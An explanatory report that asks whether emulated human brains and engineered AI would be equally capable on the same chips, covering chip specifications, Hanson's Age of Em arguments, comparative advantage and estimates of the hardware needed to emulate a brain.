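# Does Matching Hardware Imply Matching Capability Between Emulated Humans and Engineered AI?

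## What is being compared, and what would equal hardware mean?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's mind into software. Scientists would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of it, and run the model, which should then think and act much as the person would. Engineered AI already exists. Developers design a program, today usually a large neural network, and train it until it performs well, without copying anyone's brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this approach "de novo" (from the ground up).

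Emulated humans and engineered AIs would both run on ordinary computer chips, and some forecasts and safety plans are based on the assumption that they would be about equally capable on the same chips. Nobody can check this equal-hardware assumption directly, because no emulation of a human exists, but its parts can be tested separately. "Equal" and "capable" can each mean several things, though, and two minds can match in one sense and differ enormously in another.

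### Emulated brains

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each one collects signals from others, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along the neuron's fibre to junctions called synapses, where it influences other neurons. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes their strength. This lasting change, called plasticity, is the basis of learning and memory.

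*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers would turn a brain into a program. They record the activity of living brains to learn how neurons behave. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice under an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. This produces a wiring diagram, and the recordings help fill in what it lacks, such as how readily a given type of cell fires. The result is a huge collection of equations, a few for each neuron and synapse. Running the emulation means computing these equations step by step, with each step typically covering a tenth of a millisecond, and with input from a real or virtual body.

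This report uses "emulation" in the strict sense of Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes that lead to them. In their notation, the brain's state *x* changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) for input *I*, and the brain produces outputs *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A program with its own state and its own rule *F* simulates the brain if the same inputs give the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f* once the two sets of states are matched up. A brain is probably chaotic, so no copy would track the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

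Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it. A diary contains too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

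This distinction affects how much hardware each approach needs. A program that only has to get the outputs right can use any shortcut its designers find. An emulation has to go through the brain's own steps, and the computation this takes depends on the level of detail its builders choose. The simplest common model of a spiking neuron needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, experts mostly favoured levels four to six, which range from tracking spikes to tracking the chemistry inside cells. No experiment has since settled which level is needed.

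### Engineered networks

An artificial neural network also consists of units and connections. The strength of each connection is a number, called a weight or parameter, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. But these networks resemble brains only loosely. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping.

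Such a network has two phases, training and inference. In training, it predicts the next token (roughly a word or part of one) in a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over an enormous body of text. In inference, people use the finished network. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the weights stay fixed during this phase. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, then produces the answer token by token.

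Brains have no such division, since people keep learning while they work. An emulation would do the same only if its builders included the rules of plasticity. The reference models that Zanichelli and colleagues use for their hardware estimates leave out long-term plasticity, so a person emulated that way could not form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls this a frozen emulation and says it would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

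### Equal in what respect?

Most of what a chip offers can be described with three numbers. The first is its arithmetic speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations on decimal numbers it can do each second. The second is its memory, the amount of data it can hold ready for use, in gigabytes. The third is its bandwidth, the speed at which data can move between memory and the arithmetic circuits. The usual yardstick is the H100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA. NVIDIA lists it as having 80 gigabytes of memory, 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth and a power draw of up to 700 watts.

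Its successor, the H200, has the same listed arithmetic speed and maximum power, but NVIDIA reports that it runs language models up to twice as fast because it has more memory and bandwidth. According to SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H200*, the next chip, the B200, exceeds the H200 in arithmetic speed, memory, bandwidth, maximum power and hourly rent, each by a different factor.

| | H200 relative to H100 | B200 relative to H200 |
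|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (8-bit numbers) | 1.00× | 2.27× |
| Memory | 1.76× | 1.28× |
| Bandwidth | 1.43× | 1.67× |
| Maximum power | 1.00× | 1.43× |
| Hourly rent | not listed | 1.30× |

"Equal hardware" could mean equal FLOP/s, memory, bandwidth, energy or money, and the choice can determine whether the emulated human or the engineered AI is more capable. For example, a B200 does 2.27 times the arithmetic of an H200 at 1.30 times the price, so a dollar spent on B200s buys about 1.75 times as much arithmetic but slightly less memory. Switching to B200s on the same budget would therefore greatly help a mind that needs arithmetic, but not one that mainly needs memory.

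Which resource a program needs most follows from a rule that engineers call the roofline, set out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026):

achievable speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is the chip's peak FLOP/s, *B* its bandwidth, and *I* the number of operations the program performs on each byte it fetches. For 16-bit numbers, the H100's peak is about 990 trillion FLOP/s (NVIDIA's headline figure is double that, and assumes the chip can skip many zeros). Dividing this peak by the bandwidth gives roughly 295 operations per byte, and a program that does fewer leaves arithmetic circuits idle. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), generating text takes about two operations per byte of weights, so a chip generating text for a single user leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the arithmetic speed of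 NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

Memory limits brain models too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ operations per second) and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent NVIDIA chip, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Matching hardware by FLOP/s would therefore mean using one chip for the mouse brain, rather than the four to seven needed to match its memory.

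A brain simulation can use less of the same chip's computing power than a neural network can. Most of an H100's arithmetic speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Neural networks mostly do this kind of multiplication, while simulated neurons produce scattered, irregular work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore counts only the chip's ordinary cores for a brain simulation. These deliver 67 trillion FLOP/s at standard 32-bit precision, or about 130 trillion at 16-bit, which is between a fifteenth and a seventh of what a neural network can use.

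For comparing minds, the simplest and most useful definition of equal hardware is the same physical chips for the same length of time. This holds price and power limits constant and lets each program use whichever parts of the chip suit it. It favours the kind of mind that manufacturers have designed their chips for, but those are the chips that exist in quantity.

### Capable in what sense?

People who call one mind more capable than another may mean that it gives better answers, answers sooner, gets more done with the same chips, or can learn new things.

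An emulated brain can run slowly without thinking any less well. Schons recounts that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model of 86 billion simplified neurons at 1/120th of natural speed. Its wiring was largely guesswork, but if it had been a perfect copy of a brilliant physicist, an hour's thought would have taken five days and been just as good.

Speed and output per chip come apart as well, and here the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, considers a model with *N* weights of *p* bytes each on one chip with bandwidth *B* and arithmetic speed *C*, answering *b* users at once. The time to produce one token for every user is

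max( *pN* / *B* , 2*Nb* / *C* )

The first term is the time to read all the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. An H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read 8 billion two-byte weights, so a single user gets about 210 tokens per second. But once the chip has fetched a weight, it can apply that weight to many users' texts. Up to about 295 users can share the chip before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and each still gets the same speed, so the chip's total output rises almost 300 times. Real systems gain less because each conversation also needs its own memory.

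The sharing works because all the users draw on the same frozen weights. Emulations of two different people would have no wiring to share, and two copies of one person would diverge once their synapses changed. An emulation that can learn therefore loses a saving that engineered AI relies on heavily.

Learning is the hardest of these abilities to compare. An engineered model can use whatever its prompt contains, but its weights don't change until someone trains it again. A human-like learner may perform worse than the model at first but better after a month on the job, so anyone comparing the two has to state how long the comparison lasts.

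### Work per chip-hour

A single ratio can take in quality, speed and hardware together:

work per chip-hour = (quality-adjusted work per hour of one running mind) / (chips that mind occupies)

"Quality-adjusted" means counting only results that pass the same check, whoever produced them. Learning appears as a change in the numerator over time. The denominator can be a fraction, since many instances of an engineered model share chips.

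In an invented example, an emulation occupies 10 chips and completes 5 sound reports an hour, or 0.5 per chip-hour. A group of 8 chips serves 40 instances of an engineered model, so each instance occupies 0.2 of a chip. Each instance finishes a report every five hours and half of the reports fail the check, leaving 0.1 sound reports an hour, or 0.5 per chip-hour. The emulation and the model have equal output per chip-hour, even though one emulation does the work of fifty instances. The ratio is not a useful comparison for tasks that one of the minds cannot do at all, such as a proof it always gets wrong, because more attempts would not produce a correct result.

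The equal-hardware assumption is that an emulation and the best engineered AI, running on the same chips at the same date and over the same period, would do about the same amount of quality-adjusted work per chip-hour across a broad range of mental tasks. A shortfall on either side is a competitiveness gap.

Work per chip-hour is the number of operations a mind runs on the chip in an hour multiplied by the useful work it gets from each one. Using equal chips constrains only the number of operations, and only loosely. If arithmetic speed were the limit for both the emulation and the AI, an emulation confined to a fifteenth of the H100's speed would need software that did fifteen times as much useful work per operation to match an AI running at full speed.

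Software can differ greatly in efficiency even between minds of the same kind. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divided the accuracy of small language models by the power they drew, and found that this ratio improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Better chips accounted for a factor of 1.7 and better models for 3.1. On the same chip, the 2025 model would therefore still have about three times the accuracy per watt of the 2023 model, though both are engineered networks built only two years apart. Eth presumes that an emulation would need more hardware than even an AI based loosely on the brain's principles, because the emulation has to simulate so many details of the brain's workings. Anyone who expects an emulation and an engineered AI to match on equal hardware needs a positive argument about their software, of the kind the economist Robin Hanson has tried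 to supply.

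## Why would anyone expect equal capability?

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described an economy in which emulated humans, or "ems", do most of the work. He assumed that other AI would be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when ems arrived. Ems would then have no serious rival, so it would hardly matter which kind of mind made better use of a chip. Bayesian Investor (2016), in a review of the book, doubted that assumption most, particularly the idea that human-level intelligence is too complex for anyone to understand soon.

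Hanson later made a case that relies much less on slow progress elsewhere, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The post is probably from 2019, because it mentions a companion piece from "January" that takes up an idea he blogged about in 2018, the blog's 2018 sitemap lists neither the post nor its companion, and Windows 10 was still the current version when he wrote. He was therefore writing before chatbots became widespread, and the software he had in mind was mostly written by hand.

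Hanson begins with old and new technologies in general. Nearly all road traffic runs on asphalt rather than gravel, and most large buildings in hot, rich places have air-conditioning. But people still walk, wear wool and buy paper books. He argues that an old technology survives when the new one's advantage varies a lot between uses relative to its average.

Mental work varies enormously, and so do the people and programs that do it. This suggests that computers should displace people slowly, task by task, as machines have done with manual work. But computers have an advantage in all mental work because their hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same. Hanson accepts that this could be enough for computers to take over almost all of it. Emulation would remove the advantage because human minds could run on the same chips. Only the software would differ, and he expects brain software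 to stay competitive in many jobs for a long time. Emulated humans would even take back some jobs that people had recently lost to computers.

This conclusion is weaker than the equal-hardware assumption. Hanson thinks his scenario would remain relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income, and they could earn that much even if engineered AI were far better at most things. He has become more confident in this weaker claim, raising the chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future from at least 5% in the book to 80% in the post. Expecting equal capability requires all of Hanson's premises and at least one more.

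### The hardware advantage

Ems would benefit from better chips. If the price of computing halves, the cost of running an em at a given speed also halves. But two programs can both benefit from cheaper chips even if one needs a thousand times as many chips as the other.

Horgan reports in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that Hanson compares emulation to moving old software to a new computer. Programmers can rewrite the software for the new machine, which requires understanding the software. Or they can write an emulator that imitates the old machine and run the software unchanged. With an emulator, they don't need to understand the software, but the new computer uses part of its computing power to imitate the old one.

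This cost could be especially high for brains because, as Hanson observes in the companion post *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, evolution never separated the brain's hardware from its software. Nobody can therefore copy the software and leave the cells behind.

The prediction that ems would win back jobs also depends on when they arrive. Suppose a person does a job for $40 an hour, and a program takes it over by doing it equally well for $20. An em that offers to do it for $5 would win it back. But if the program's price has fallen to $1 by then, the program keeps the job. Ems can win back only the work that programs do for less than people charge but more than ems charge, and there is less such work the longer engineered AI has had to improve.

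### Integrated brains and modular code

The companion post explains why Hanson expects brain software to do well. Programmers keep complicated software manageable through abstraction and modularity. Abstraction replaces many similar pieces of code with a few general ones. Modularity limits how much the pieces depend on each other, so that a change to one forces few changes elsewhere.

Brain tissue takes up room and burns a lot of energy, so evolution had to work in a small space. To fit in a new ability, it could add tissue, delete something old, or represent what was already there more compactly. Hanson thinks eons of this produced software that is tangled but extremely well organised. Programmers have plenty of memory, so they write something new. The result is modular but sloppy, and it "rots", meaning each change makes the next one harder until somebody starts again from scratch.

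If this is right, ems should be best at broad, stable tasks that depend on many other tasks, such as running an organisation. Engineered software should be best at narrow tasks that change quickly. Hanson also thinks it would take unrealistically large investments, for a long time, to make engineered software as good as brains at what brains do best.

However, well-organised software doesn't necessarily run efficiently. The same post concedes that abstract code may need more hardware than the simpler code it replaces, and that a brain uses all of its hardware even for a short chain of simple steps. Both reduce the amount of work an em does per chip-hour.

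Others have questioned the contrast itself. Lemire (2015), a computer scientist responding to Hanson's earlier writing on software rot, points out that a person who loses the ability to read after losing neurons may be otherwise unimpaired, which suggests that brains are modular too. He adds that programmers use test suites and version control to stop software getting worse, though he grants that young programmers especially like to start afresh. *Modularity is the Bedrock* (2026) reverses Hanson's contrast, arguing that brains are modular and today's AI systems are monolithic, and that developers should build more specialised modules. Neither objection refutes Hanson, because a brain can have specialised parts that are also densely connected. But they suggest that whether software is integrated or modular is a poor predictor of how good it is.

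A more serious difficulty is that modern AI doesn't resemble the software Hanson described. He notes in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets produces "a few parts" of artificial code, but it produces nearly all of a neural network. Developers set the number of weights before training, and all the network's abilities have to fit into them, much like the pressure that Hanson thinks organised the brain. The resulting network is also dense, tangled and hard to split into useful pieces, and it stores its knowledge in the same weights that do its processing. If tight limits on space made brains general, then by Hanson's theory we should expect large neural networks to be general too.

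Hanson proposed testing his theory on code written by other code, which he calls "code-cubed". He expects it to be even more modular than human-written code and to rot even faster. Compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions, fit this prediction, since programmers rerun the compiler rather than edit its output. But a compiler applies fixed rules, so its output is weak evidence about code written by a trained network.

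Hanson makes a related argument when explaining his bet with Joshua Fox over which kind of AI will dominate. Systems such as cities, languages and legal codes have adapted to their surroundings in great detail, and replacing them from scratch takes far more effort than modifying them. Human minds are among the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has adapted to them. Hanson therefore expects new minds that inherit all this detail to have a large advantage.

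This is the strongest part of Hanson's case, but it also favors language models. They learn from a huge amount of human writing, including the languages and legal codes on Hanson's list, so they inherit much of the detail without a brain scan. They miss what people know but never write down. An em would have that knowledge, and it might also learn new things from fewer examples.

### Variety and gradual progress

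Hanson's rule about old and new technologies can be turned into a simple model. For each task, divide the engineered AI's work per chip-hour by the em's, and take the logarithm to base 10, so that 1 means a tenfold advantage for the AI and 2 a hundredfold one. Suppose that these values follow a bell curve across tasks, with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The em is then better on a share of tasks equal to

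Φ(−*μ*/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The table gives this share for a moderate and a wide spread.

| AI's typical advantage per chip-hour | Em better, moderate spread (*σ* = 1) | Em better, wide spread (*σ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 16% | 31% |
| 100 times | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 7% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Hanson is right about variety. If the AI is typically a hundred times as productive but the spread is wide, ems would still be better at about a sixth of tasks. The numbers also show that equal hardware tells us little about relative capability, since the typical advantage could be any size.

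Hanson concedes that his argument would fail if a single team found a few key insights and quickly built a system better than everything else at almost all mental tasks. Such a system could displace humans and ems alike. He calls this scenario "pretty crazy" because progress in computer science has rarely come in such big jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

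But gradual progress can lead to the same result. If engineered AI gained a factor of ten on ems every two years, starting from equality, the figure in the moderate-spread column would fall from 50% to 2.3% in four years. Whether the progress is general matters more for ems. If each task has its own program, improving one does nothing for the others, and ems can keep the tasks that programmers have neglected. But when one network does thousands of tasks, a better network can raise performance on most of them at once, so the average advantage grows even if the spread does not.

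Hanson says that the technologies that win almost everywhere tend to have "some simple essential commonality". Large language models have such a commonality because they all learn in roughly the same way, yet many companies developed them over several years. Hanson considers a sudden invention by one team and a slow accumulation of many specialised tools. He doesn't consider many teams gradually improving the same kind of general system, which is closer to what has happened. General systems are still better at some tasks than others, which would leave some work for ems.

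Even if ems stayed competitive for what Hanson calls a long time, it might not be long by the calendar. He measures time in doublings of the economy, and in his book he expects an em economy to double every few weeks and the whole era to last a year or two.

### Bets and later statements

Hanson has also bet on ems against the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett. The bet is over whether ems will arrive before an engineered AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most mental tasks), according to *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus. In autumn 2024, the site's combined forecast from 71 people gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

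A low forecast on the bet suggests that few forecasters accept the assumption in Hanson's book that AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. It doesn't directly imply that ems would be less capable on the same chips, because the bet is about which technology comes first. If AGI comes first, ems will have to compete with it from the start.

The bet with Fox is closer to the question of equal hardware, because it counts computing power. It will be settled when non-biological minds of at least human level control more computing power than biological humans do, including their brains. Hanson wins if ems or their close descendants control more of the non-biological minds' computing power, and Fox wins if other AI does. They bet at even odds, and the stake is whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market fund is worth by then. In doubtful cases, they will ask whether the winning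 systems are more like a copy of a particular brain's connections or the general algorithms in AI journals. Language models are clearly more like the general algorithms.

Since then Hanson has sounded less committed to ems in particular. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects AI to dominate the economy, perhaps as emulations but "perhaps also in more alien forms". He has kept his other themes, even well after chatbots became popular. Cognitive Revolution's outline of *Is AGI Far?*, its February 2024 interview with him, includes a comparison of ems with language models, rot in software and in brains, and full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years.

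Others think language models have already taken the role Hanson gave to ems. Ozyrus, in *Welcome to the decade of Em*, imagines companies replacing their marketing departments with fleets of AI agents. Such agents share the economic features of ems, since their owners can copy them and run them whenever there is work. But they aren't copies of anyone's brain, so their success would be a success for engineered AI.

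### Comparative advantage when both workers need chips

The principle of comparative advantage applies to biological humans but not to ems, so it doesn't show that ems could find work if engineered AI were better at everything. Under this principle, a worker who is worse at every task can still be worth employing, because the better worker can't do everything at once.

Suppose a company has ten chips for an hour. It must settle 40 customer complaints and wants to check as many contracts as possible in the time left. The three kinds of worker perform as follows.

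| | Complaints settled | Contracts checked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered AI, per chip-hour | 10 | 100 |
| Em, per chip-hour | 8 | 20 |
| Biological human, per hour | 1 | 2 |

If the AI does everything, it needs four chips for the complaints and checks 600 contracts on the other six. If the company hires ten people who settle ten of the complaints, that frees one chip, which the AI uses to check 100 more contracts. The company gains from hiring them even though the AI is better at both tasks, because the people's time can't be turned into chip time and they have no better use for it.

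Workers may not earn much. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and the AI running on it settles a complaint in six minutes, each complaint costs 30 cents, so the company will pay a person at most 30 cents to settle one. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) concludes more generally that once computers can do all valuable work, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what the worker does.

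Ems look like much better candidates than people, but the company still checks 100 fewer contracts if it follows comparative advantage. An em is nearly as good as the AI at settling complaints, and it gives up only 2.5 contract checks for each complaint it settles, while the AI gives up ten. Comparative advantage therefore assigns the complaints to the ems and the contracts to the AI. The ems need five of the ten chips to settle 40 complaints, so the AI has five left and checks only 500 contracts. If the AI did both jobs, it would settle the same 40 complaints on four chips and check 600 contracts on the other six.

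The usual reasoning assumes that each worker adds their own hours of labor. An em doesn't, because the AI could have used the same chip for that time. The company should therefore give each chip to whichever program does more with it. The em settles eight complaints per chip-hour, which are worth $2.40 because that is what the AI would charge, but the em's chip costs $3. An em that settled 12 complaints per chip-hour would be worth running, even if it were very bad at contracts.

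Hanson's ems would have little room to cut their prices. He expects competition to push nearly all em wages to within about four times the cost of their hardware and utilities, and no em can work for less than that cost for long without a subsidy. Carl Shulman argued in 2008 that ems would face the same pressure from each other. In MinibearRex's (2012) summary, slightly better ems outcompete older ones, whose hosts can then "evict" them from their hardware.

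An em could still find work if customers wanted a human. In the example, they would have to pay more than 25% extra to have a human mind settle a complaint. Restrepo expects that people may keep some work that isn't essential to growth, and Empiricrafting, discussing Restrepo's chapter, suggests tasks where customers prefer a human or where ritual matters. But customers might not accept an em as human, and a biological person could offer the same service without using a chip.

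## How much hardware does an emulated human need?

Running an em is profitable only if its work is worth more than the rent on its chips, so profitability depends on how many chips it needs. Published estimates at first seem too far apart to be useful. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for running a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. The ordinary cores of 15 H100s would be fast enough for the lowest figure, but the highest would require about 15 quadrillion H100s.

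As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the range is this wide because nobody knows which biological details an emulation has to include. Engineers can count the operations in a given brain model fairly well, but they can't tell from the count whether the model would think like the person. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces the figures for the three levels of detail that experts at the 2007 workshop mostly favoured. The last column divides each figure by the 67 trillion FLOP/s that an H100's ordinary cores deliver.

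| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | H100s, counting arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion currents within each neuron | 10²² | 150 million |
| Metabolome | The chemistry inside cells as well | 10²⁵ | 150 billion |

The experts' preferences therefore still leave a ten-million-fold range. To get a usable number, somebody has to pick a model and cost it.

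### Two reference models

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two brain models. The simpler model uses integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron is a single point whose voltage rises with incoming signals, leaks away over time and resets after a spike. Each spike arriving at a synapse produces a smooth pulse of current. The researchers treat this model as a simplified lower bound.

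The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own voltage and Hodgkin–Huxley equations for ion flow, so a neuron's branches can do some processing before signals reach the cell body. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which a burst of spikes depletes a synapse's limited resources and weakens it. The synapse recovers within seconds.

This second model is still far from full biological realism. Besides lasting plasticity, it leaves out neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave) and glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Highly detailed neurons might need hundreds of compartments instead of five. The estimates also cover only running an emulation. Fitting its equations to data from a real brain would take further computation, and nobody has reliably estimated how much.

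For the second model, the arithmetic is as follows.

- Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 3.45 × 10⁶ FLOP/s each = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8.0 × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 14 exaFLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. Simulating a synapse takes far less compute than simulating a neuron, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron.

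The hardware requirements per neuron and per synapse come from the datasets that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026) published in *Data Repository*, and both are plausible. The model takes 10,000 steps per simulated second. Each synapse needs eight operations per step, which is about right for updating three quantities. Each neuron needs 345 operations per step, or 690 per compartment per millisecond, which is within the usual range for Hodgkin–Huxley equations. The total also agrees with the rounded figures for a human brain in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their report: about 10 exaFLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

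The website and the text of the report agree less well on the mouse. The website gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, while the text gives 0.1, which is roughly what a mouse's 70 million neurons would need without any synapses. If the higher figure is right, running a mouse brain in real time by this method would take the ordinary cores of 75 to 150 H100s, so a single chip is not fast enough after all.

### From arithmetic to memory

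The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from the 14 exaFLOP/s and calculates how many real chips an emulation would need. Its author, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, reports on the Effective Altruism Forum a doctorate in physics, time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a job as a research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. djbinder came up with the ideas and wrote most of the main text, but Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, including the one with the hardware calculation. The calculation is therefore worth checking step by step, and most of it holds up.

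The estimate should exclude the chip's tensor cores, which are fast only on dense blocks of numbers. The brain's wiring can be written as such a block, with a row and a column for every neuron, but only about one entry in 43 million would be a real synapse, so tensor cores would spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero. Counting tensor cores, xAI's Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of about 100 exaFLOP/s, seven times what the reference model needs. Its ordinary cores alone provide 6.7 exaFLOP/s, so the model needs about 209,000 chips, or roughly two such clusters.

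Even that is too few, because the chips also have to fetch the data. At 16 bytes per synapse, the whole set takes up 2.7 petabytes, which would fit in the memory of 34,000 H100s. But an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory once. To run in real time, a program that updates every synapse at every step would have to do this every tenth of a millisecond, so on 34,000 chips it would run about 240 times slower than a brain. Spreading the synapses over enough chips to reach real time would take eight or nine million of them. The memo's estimate of 400,000 to a million chips assumes that clever reuse of data could cut this number by a factor of ten or more.

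Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9% of the updates nothing has happened at the synapse. Between spikes, each of the synapse's three quantities simply decays towards its resting level. A quantity that is a distance *d*₀ from rest will be at a distance

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ · e^(−*t*/*τ*)

after time *t*, where *τ* sets how quickly it decays. A program can therefore ignore the synapse until a spike arrives, then use the formula to work out in one go what thousands of small steps would have produced. Programmers call this event-driven simulation. Each event costs about 100 operations, while stepping through a full second costs 80,000. If neurons fire *r* times a second, the work per synapse falls by a factor of 800/*r*.

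The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because ions keep flowing through the neurons' compartments whether or not a spike arrives, so the neurons still need an update at every step. At one spike per second, the computation for synapses falls from 1.36 × 10¹⁹ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but the computation for neurons stays at 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the total falls only 44-fold. Neurons go from 2% of the total to about 95%.

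Two practical problems reduce the saving further. When a neuron fires, its 2,000 or so synapses are scattered across memory, and GPUs such as the H100 are slow at collecting scattered data. In one benchmark, this made event-driven synapses about three times less efficient than ordinary ones. Many spikes also have to travel between chips. Nobody has published a benchmark for this with tens of thousands of chips, but the memo's guess is that it could reduce the saving by another factor of two to five. The memo's overall estimate is a saving of 10 to 50 times, with the lower part of that range described as easier to defend.

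Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce memory, since each synapse must be stored even between spikes. Adding lasting plasticity requires only modest extra arithmetic because learning is slow, but a record of recent activity must be stored for each synapse, which roughly doubles its size to 32 bytes. The memo assumes that the brain's learning rules have already been discovered, which is a separate problem. Storing many of the values as 16-bit rather than 32-bit numbers recovers some of the space. The remaining option is pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses.

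| What the emulation stores | Memory | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, without lasting plasticity | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| With lasting plasticity | 5 petabytes | 63,000 |
| With many values shortened to 16 bits | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |
| With about 40% of synapses also pruned | 2 petabytes | 25,000 |
| With about 70% of synapses also pruned | 1 petabyte | 12,500 |

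The memo rounds the last three rows to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents for its pessimistic, central and optimistic estimates. The central estimate depends on pruning, which nobody has validated for detailed brain simulations. Synapse strengths vary enormously, so deleting the weakest might do little harm at first. But learning can strengthen a weak synapse, so an emulation that has to keep learning may need the deleted ones. Until someone tests this, 40,000 chips is the safer figure, though the unpruned total would rise to 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips, if the plasticity records need full precision.

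### Speed and rent

The memo gives about five times human speed as the maximum for an emulation on this hardware. All the chips must finish one step before any of them starts the next, and at human speed a step lasts 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step to update them. At five times human speed, a step would last 20 microseconds, leaving about 9 for everything else. At ten times, a step would last only 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons.

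That looks optimistic, even by the memo's own numbers. The 11-microsecond figure holds only if the chips run at their peak arithmetic speed, which programs rarely achieve. At half of peak, updating the neurons would take 23 microseconds, which would make five times human speed impossible.

Bandwidth is an even tighter limit. The memo assumes that each synaptic event requires 64 bytes of reading and writing, and that scattered access achieves only 10% to 30% of a chip's peak bandwidth. In the central case, with pruning and one spike per second, each chip would need to move about 0.31 terabytes a second to run at human speed, and could move between 0.34 and 1.0. The emulation could therefore run at one to three times human speed, but not five. If neurons fire three times a second, it would barely keep up with a person even at the best access rate in the range.

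At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million for a year of continuous use. The unpruned version costs twice as much. The memo compares this with a senior knowledge worker, who costs about $200 an hour. The emulation is 200 times as expensive if it runs at human speed, and 40 times as expensive if it runs at the hoped-for five times human speed. Hanson's ems are supposed to win jobs by undercutting people. Hardware would have to become about 8,000 times cheaper for an em running at human speed to charge $5 an hour, as in the example of the em that wins back a job.

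There would also be very few ems. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. If all of these chips ran only emulations, there would be 2,000 emulated people. With 1% of the chips, there would be 20.

### Which assumptions matter most?

Since memory determines the number of chips, ignoring tensor cores hardly affects it. If a programmer found a way to use them fully, the emulation might run faster, provided the neurons' arithmetic was what limited its speed, but it would still need every chip for storage. For the same reason, a mistake in the memo's appendix doesn't change the number of chips. The calculation counts the benefit of 16-bit arithmetic twice, once by halving the number of operations and again by doubling the speed of the chip. The arithmetic should require about 10,000 chips instead of 5,000, but storage already requires more than 10,000.

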